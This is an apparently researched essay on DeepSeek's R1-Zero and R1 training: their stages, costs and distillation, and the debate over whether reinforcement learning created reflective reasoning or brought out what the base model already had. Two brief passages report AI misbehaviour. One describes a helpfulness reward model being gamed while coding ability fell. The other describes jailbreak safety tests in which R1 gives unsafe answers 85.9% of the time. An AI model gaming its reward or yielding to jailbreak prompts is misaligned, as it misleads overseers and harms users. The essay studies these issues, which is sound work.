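Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favored length. DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Researchers disagree about whether training created this behavior or brought out something the base model already had.

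R1-Zero was much weaker outside mathematics and science. On LiveCodeBench it scored 50.0%, compared with 63.4% for the September version of o1. Training also made it worse at following instructions, lowering its score from the base model's 58.6% to 46.6% on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions on which Tülu 3 had improved. The Tülu team's excessive training run had similarly damaged that model's general abilities. R1-Zero also mixed languages within an answer, and its writing was hard to read.

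### How much larger the run was

Tülu 3's standard setting for its 8B model used 100,000 answers. R1-Zero's 5.3 million were about 53 times as many.

The gap in computation was much bigger because R1-Zero's answers were longer. Tülu 3 limited each response to 2,048 tokens, so its 100,000 responses contained at most about 205 million tokens. If we assume, for illustration, that R1-Zero's answers averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled about 27 billion tokens, or 130 times Tülu 3's maximum. R1-Zero also used 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with Tülu 3's 8 billion. Together, these differences suggest that R1-Zero used several hundred times as much computation.

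The number of answers alone had a precedent, however. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question, so a single pass through its 144,000 questions would have produced about 9 million. Those responses came from a 7B model and were limited to 1,024 tokens each. Between February 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek mainly increased the size of the model and the length of its reasoning.

DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, the total comes to $294,000. This excludes both the pretraining of V3, which was much more expensive, and the earlier experiments, such as those on a model with about 30 billion parameters that convinced DeepSeek to scale up.

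### R1's four stages

DeepSeek wanted a model that people could use, so for R1 it alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. The last column covers the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 17.1% |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 23.2% |
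| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| After fine-tuning on filtered samples | 78.1% | 33.2% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 34.4% |

**Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning, each ending in a summary for the user. It did this to prevent the instability it had seen early in reinforcement learning when starting directly from the base model. The resulting model scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, probably because a few thousand examples could teach the style of long reasoning but only part of the skill.

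**First reinforcement learning.** This stage repeated R1-Zero's training from the new starting point and added a reward for keeping to one language. The added reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so reasoning that is 90% English scores 0.9 on an English question. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct answer with mixed-language reasoning still scores at least as high as a wrong one with reasoning entirely in English. In a separate test on a 7B model, language mixing got steadily worse without this reward. With it, math scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

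**Fine-tuning on filtered samples.** DeepSeek used the model from the previous stage to write about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, then trained V3-Base on the whole collection.

**Final reinforcement learning.** The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined the fixed checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It added little on AIME but about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on ArenaHard, two tests in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. DeepSeek also saw a reward model go wrong in one experiment, where the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

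The final R1 did better than R1-Zero on most benchmarks, but R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese high school math olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). On AIME, R1 led by less than one problem out of 30. The extra training stages mainly made the model useful. The IFEval score rose from R1-Zero's 46.6% to 83.3%, and the Codeforces rating from 1,444 to 2,029.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December version of o1. Their scores on AIME 2024 were practically the same, 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. The 2025 AIME is a better test because its problems can't have been in R1's training data. R1 solved 75% of them, o1 solved 80%, and DeepSeek's earlier chat model, V3, solved 22%.

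### Where R1 reuses the STaR loop

R1's third stage is close to one round of STaR, because DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a model on them. The most striking similarity is that DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, as Zelikman and colleagues had gone back to the original GPT-J. It could have continued from the model it had just trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 74.0% on AIME, but it passed on that model's progress only through the data. The retrained model scored 78.1%, so training on the filtered solutions preserved the earlier model's performance on this test and slightly improved it.

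DeepSeek changed several details. It sampled many solutions per question, as Yuan and colleagues had, and gave no hints. It removed correct solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. For questions that a fixed rule couldn't grade, it had V3 compare the model's answer with the known one.

| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 6,094 |
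| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The cold start used a similar filter. The January version mentions several sources for the cold-start examples, including models prompted to reflect and verify, and R1-Zero answers edited by people. The revised version describes sampling several R1-Zero answers per question, keeping the correct and readable ones, and rewriting them in a more natural style.

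R1 differs from STaR mainly in where the good solutions came from. STaR improved its model only by fine-tuning on filtered answers. For R1, reinforcement learning had already produced a strong model with long reasoning. DeepSeek inherited the filtering idea but used it only to turn that model's output into clean training data.

For general questions, DeepSeek asked for R1's reasoning to be in short paragraphs with a conversational tone, and human annotators checked the results. The friendly "Okay, I need to help the user" in R1's reasoning was therefore partly a design choice, so R1-Zero is the better model for studying what the reward alone produced.

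### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek then used the same roughly 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models, without any reinforcement learning. The last row of the table shows a 32B base model that DeepSeek instead trained directly with R1-Zero's method.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 52.7% | 16.9% |
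| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 83.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 80.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 80.0% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 83.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 86.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 40.2% |

Even the smallest model beat GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME, though it did only about half as well as GPT-4o in programming.

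At 32 billion parameters, imitating R1 worked far better than learning from checked answers. The model that learned from checked answers trained for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, about as many as R1-Zero, but ended up roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME. A 7B model distilled from R1 did better than both.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, the teacher model, so it shows what is cheapest only for someone who already has R1. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also found that applying reinforcement learning to the distilled models improved them significantly, but it published only the results for the models without that step.

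The same kind of training improved the 32B model much less than it improved V3-Base, which helps explain why earlier groups working with small models saw so little improvement.

### What the credits show about descent

The revised paper states who did what, which makes it possible to follow some of the ideas through people.

| Person | Earlier DeepSeek work | Credited role in R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Junxiao Song | DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Proposed GRPO, wrote its first version and introduced rule-based rewards for math |
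| Peiyi Wang | Math-Shepherd, DeepSeekMath | With Daya Guo, showed that outcome rewards lead to long chains of thought, and created R1-Zero |
| Daya Guo | DeepSeekMath | The same result, and stable reinforcement learning for V3's type of network |
| Zhihong Shao | Math-Shepherd, DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Helped lead the work on math data, rewards and evaluation |
| Zhibin Gou | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Proposed the much larger clipping limit |

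DeepSeek lists GRPO and the rule-based rewards separately from the discovery about long reasoning. This supports the view that DeepSeek produced R1-Zero with tools it already had. The tools kept changing, however, as Wang and Runxin Xu refined GRPO and Gou changed its clipping.

The citations in the January version support this too. DeepSeek cites Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath as its own earlier evidence that reinforcement learning helps with reasoning, and says that both depended heavily on supervised data. In this account, R1-Zero continues that work without the supervised data. Among outside attempts to match o1, DeepSeek lists only SCoRe, Google DeepMind's self-correction method, under reinforcement learning.

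The credits are limited evidence because DeepSeek wrote them itself, after it knew which ideas had succeeded. They can show that Song brought rule-based rewards to R1's math training, but not whether Song had read about them elsewhere first.

### Weights, review and early reproductions

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models. The smaller models mattered in practice because few people could run R1, which DeepSeek's own example runs on 16 H800 chips. R1-Zero's weights mattered more to researchers, who could examine a model that had learned its reasoning without imitating examples.

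The revised paper announces the release of the training data, but it has only "xxx" where the address should be. The next sentence mentions an attachment for the review, so the referees may have had data that the public did not.

Peer review of this kind was unusual for an AI company. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added details about its data and safety. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, referee Subbarao Kambhampati said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve the method. But he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside such models.

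DeepSeek's safety tests show a risk of releasing R1's weights. When DeepSeek combined harmful questions with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for V3. A separate filter on DeepSeek's own service reduced R1's rate to 4.3%, but people who download the weights have to build their own filter to get that protection.

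By January 24, four days after the release, researchers had published TinyZero, an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training by applying its method to small models on simple tasks such as Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Hugging Face started Open R1 the same month to build a fully open version of the whole process. Huan Sun, the Ohio State researcher, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to September.

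These projects tested whether the recipe works on other models and data. They couldn't repeat DeepSeek's run, because that would require the original questions and far more computing power than most groups had.

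## Whether the training created long reasoning or brought it out

DeepSeek's most distinctive claim about R1-Zero is that nobody taught it to reflect. The prompt included no instruction to check its work, the model saw no example solutions during reinforcement learning, and the reward depended only on the answer and the layout. Yet the trained model often stopped to question its own steps. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. Skeptics think the base model could already do it and that training only made it more common.

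The claim combines three statements, and each could be true without the others:

1. The base model did not reflect or check its work before reinforcement learning.
2. Rewarding correct answers made this behavior grow.
3. The trained model can solve problems that the base model could not.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence is a response from a partly trained R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers too.

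The excerpt shows the model reconsidering, but not whether this helped. On its second pass it squares both sides, just as it did on the first, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches a new idea or an answer.

DeepSeek also uses "aha moment" for the sudden rise of the word "wait" late in training. Its other statistic, the five- to sevenfold increase in ten reflective words, is hard to interpret because the responses were also getting longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that R1-Zero's responses to MATH questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted total occurrences, as its wording suggests, reflective words may have made up no more of the text at the end of training than at the start. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in almost any long text.

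The rise of "wait" is better evidence, because the word was almost absent at first. But its use began to rise sharply at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, so longer responses may explain part of that rise as well.

### Self-correction before any reinforcement learning

Earlier studies had found reflective phrases in the base models that other groups used to reproduce R1-Zero, but had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures and searched for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again". They also used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each response contained reflection, and combined the two methods to remove false alarms.

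Nearly every base model they tested, including V3-Base, reflected at least sometimes. When asked about the number of elements in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a formula that simplifies to the correct answer, n(n + 1)/2.

So reflection was already present before reinforcement learning. Its frequency is less clear, because a question counted as showing reflection even if only one of its eight responses did. Reflection was more common in R1-Zero's responses, and V3-Base's correct responses were about an eighth as long as R1-Zero's.

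DeepSeek's account is closer to the skeptics' view than its talk of emergence suggests. In the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, it says that V3-Base had seen a significant volume of reasoning because its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve.

Some of that text came from OpenAI's models, but a model can also learn self-correction from text that people wrote. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. They found passages in which the writer checks a result or abandons a failing approach, though not many.

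DeepSeek experimented with Qwen2-Math-7B, which it says had not been trained on reasoning trajectories because the model predates o1. The model's training data could still have included ordinary human text in which someone notices a mistake and fixes it.

### Why some base models improve and others stall

Even if the base model already reflects, reward might explain why it reflects much more after training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Countdown, the number game that TinyZero used. For example, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

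They trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, in the same way, using PPO for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. The researchers tracked four habits:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that fails
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

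Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama from the start, and its accuracy rose as it verified and backtracked more. Llama rarely did either, even late in training.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one full of placeholder text, left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone were not enough.

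They got a similar result by continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical text, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if the text was rich in the four habits, but improved much less if the text contained few of them.

These experiments support the idea that reward increases reflection, but only if the model already reflects sometimes. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced the other two, presumably because they were less useful in this game. The main limitation is that all of this evidence comes from small models playing Countdown.

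Responses may have grown longer partly because DeepSeekMath's GRPO divides by response length. Liu and colleagues argue that this division, which softens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, pushes a model toward longer wrong answers. When they removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, a 1.5B Qwen model wrote much shorter wrong answers and remained about as accurate.

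It's unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. DeepSeek writes R1's objective in terms of whole responses, which leaves open whether DeepSeek divided by response length. The bias also favors short correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew about as much as its wrong ones, so it is unlikely to be the main reason its answers got longer.

Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question and found that, for nearly half of the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection may still be useful, since a model may reflect mostly when a solution is already going badly.

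### Gains from random rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported a stranger result in *Spurious Rewards*. (The first author is Rulin Shao of the University of Washington, not Zhihong Shao of DeepSeekMath. Lambert is a co-author.) The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with increasingly bad rewards. The model scored 49.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems before this training.

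| When a response earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| Its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| At random, half of the time | 21.4 |
| It put an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had.

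Shao and colleagues trace much of it to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its responses, the untrained model wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it had no way to run the code. These responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% or 35% for its other responses (the paper gives both figures). Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to more than 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

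On average, random rewards shouldn't favor any habit, because a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. The researchers attribute the bias they found to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move before the next batch of samples.

With ε at 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 can matter. Below that limit, clipping cancels any update that would lower the probability further but still allows updates that raise it. Random updates therefore make likely tokens more likely on average. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can cross either one, so clipping doesn't favor it in the same way. Overall, this strengthens what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains varied by chance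 from run to run.

By contrast, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One reason is that code reasoning didn't work for them. Some never wrote code, and one OLMo model wrote it 98% of the time but did better without it. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data ended, the poor rewards changed even that model's scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

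The low starting score probably exaggerates the gain too. Liu and colleagues found that the same untrained model scored 50.6% on these 500 problems with Qwen's standard template but 69.0% with no template. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%. The two studies used different test settings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gain may just be recovery from a poor prompt. The 78.5% reached by training on correct answers is harder to explain this way. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the random-reward study.

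Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes three competing explanations:

- Clipping strengthens habits from pretraining.
- The model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
- Stronger models benefit more, whichever family they belong to. On this view, the effect of clipping is too small to matter.

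*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters too. Its researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem preceded the strings. The pattern was the same with Qwen and Llama, so the effect is not entirely specific to Qwen.

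Clipping is unlikely to explain R1's gains. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which makes the upper clipping limit very high and puts the lower one below zero, where it never applies. R1-Zero also trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 300 in the main random-reward experiments, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. None of these studies tried random rewards on V3-Base, so we don't know how much of that improvement they would have produced.

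The random-reward results cast more doubt on small reproductions of R1-Zero, many of which used Qwen models. If such a study has neither a random-reward control nor a second model family, a large gain is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the answer check.

### Problems the base model could not solve

To find out whether training adds new abilities, researchers usually compare the trained model and its base model on pass@k with a large k. DeepSeekMath used this test in 2024 and found almost no change.

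If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time. It scores 5% with one attempt, but with 128 attempts it has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem. Training might produce a model that always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The trained model is far more useful with one attempt, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts.

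Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as reinforcement learning went on. They also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model reasoning patterns it had lacked.

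One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 128 attempts about 12% of the time. In a 2025 study, Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct too. On this stricter measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

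That result depends on the judge, and it doesn't mean that outcome rewards reliably produce sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the outcome was not enough to ensure that cutting a chain of thought short would change the model's answer, or that a second model could work out the answer from the chain.

Another reply is that most runs were too short. In ProRL, also from 2025, researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that its starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts the starting model had. But DeepSeek had distilled that starting model from R1, so the result is better evidence that long training helps than of what reinforcement learning does to a base model.

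The cleanest test came in December 2025, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled all of their models' training data, whereas nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model was trained on. Their models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on artificial word problems about settings such as zoos and schools. The number of arithmetic operations set a problem's difficulty, and a solution counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses rarely counted.

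The researchers pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied GRPO at four levels of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve sometimes but not reliably. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved.

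In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that came from a second setting, using only its simplest problems. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting when the share was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded when it was 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

This does much to reconcile the two sides, because standard math and programming tests mostly cover material that base models have already seen. It leaves open how difficult the AIME was for V3-Base, though a starting score of 15.6% suggests that many of the problems were in the useful range, difficult but not out of reach. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 90.0% of the problems within 64 attempts but gives no comparable figure for V3-Base, so the published scores can't show whether R1-Zero gained new abilities or became more reliable.

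Research in 2026 has mostly turned to how reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training has trouble going beyond the base model, since the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and proposes a curriculum as the remedy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new solutions from simpler skills the model already has.

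The last argument shows that part of the dispute is about definitions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.08% of attempts, and would probably fail 128 times in a row. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it solves the problem in about 36% of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how the term is defined, but it is a very large improvement for someone who needs one correct answer.

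### How much credit belongs to the base model

If reward strengthens behavior that base models already have, progress in pretraining helps explain why R1-Zero succeeded where earlier attempts gained little. The most direct evidence is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama 3.2 3B and averaged each version's scores over five math benchmarks.

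| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With further pretraining on mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With math questions and answers as well | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Better pretraining data roughly tripled the final score. The version that started with the lowest score finished with the highest, so a base model's initial score can be a poor guide to how much it will gain. These results and Gandhi's experiments are good evidence that pretraining affects how much small models gain from reinforcement learning.

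Applying this explanation to R1's history takes more guesswork. The earlier results fit, since GPT-2 was too weak even to start STaR's loop on addition, and DeepSeek's own early 7B and 16B models failed where Qwen2-Math-7B later improved. But the earlier runs also had easier problems, shorter responses and usually a stronger KL penalty than R1-Zero. To separate these causes, someone would have to pretrain a model like V3 without its reasoning text and then repeat R1-Zero's training. By Lambert's figures, the pretraining alone would cost about 20 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning.

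The evidence rules out the strongest reading of DeepSeek's claim, that reward created reflection from nothing. V3-Base already reflected occasionally, and R1-Zero was still new in showing how far reward could strengthen that behavior. Some of the credit therefore belongs to V3's pretraining rather than to the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also did that pretraining, which Amodei had found more interesting than the reinforcement learning.
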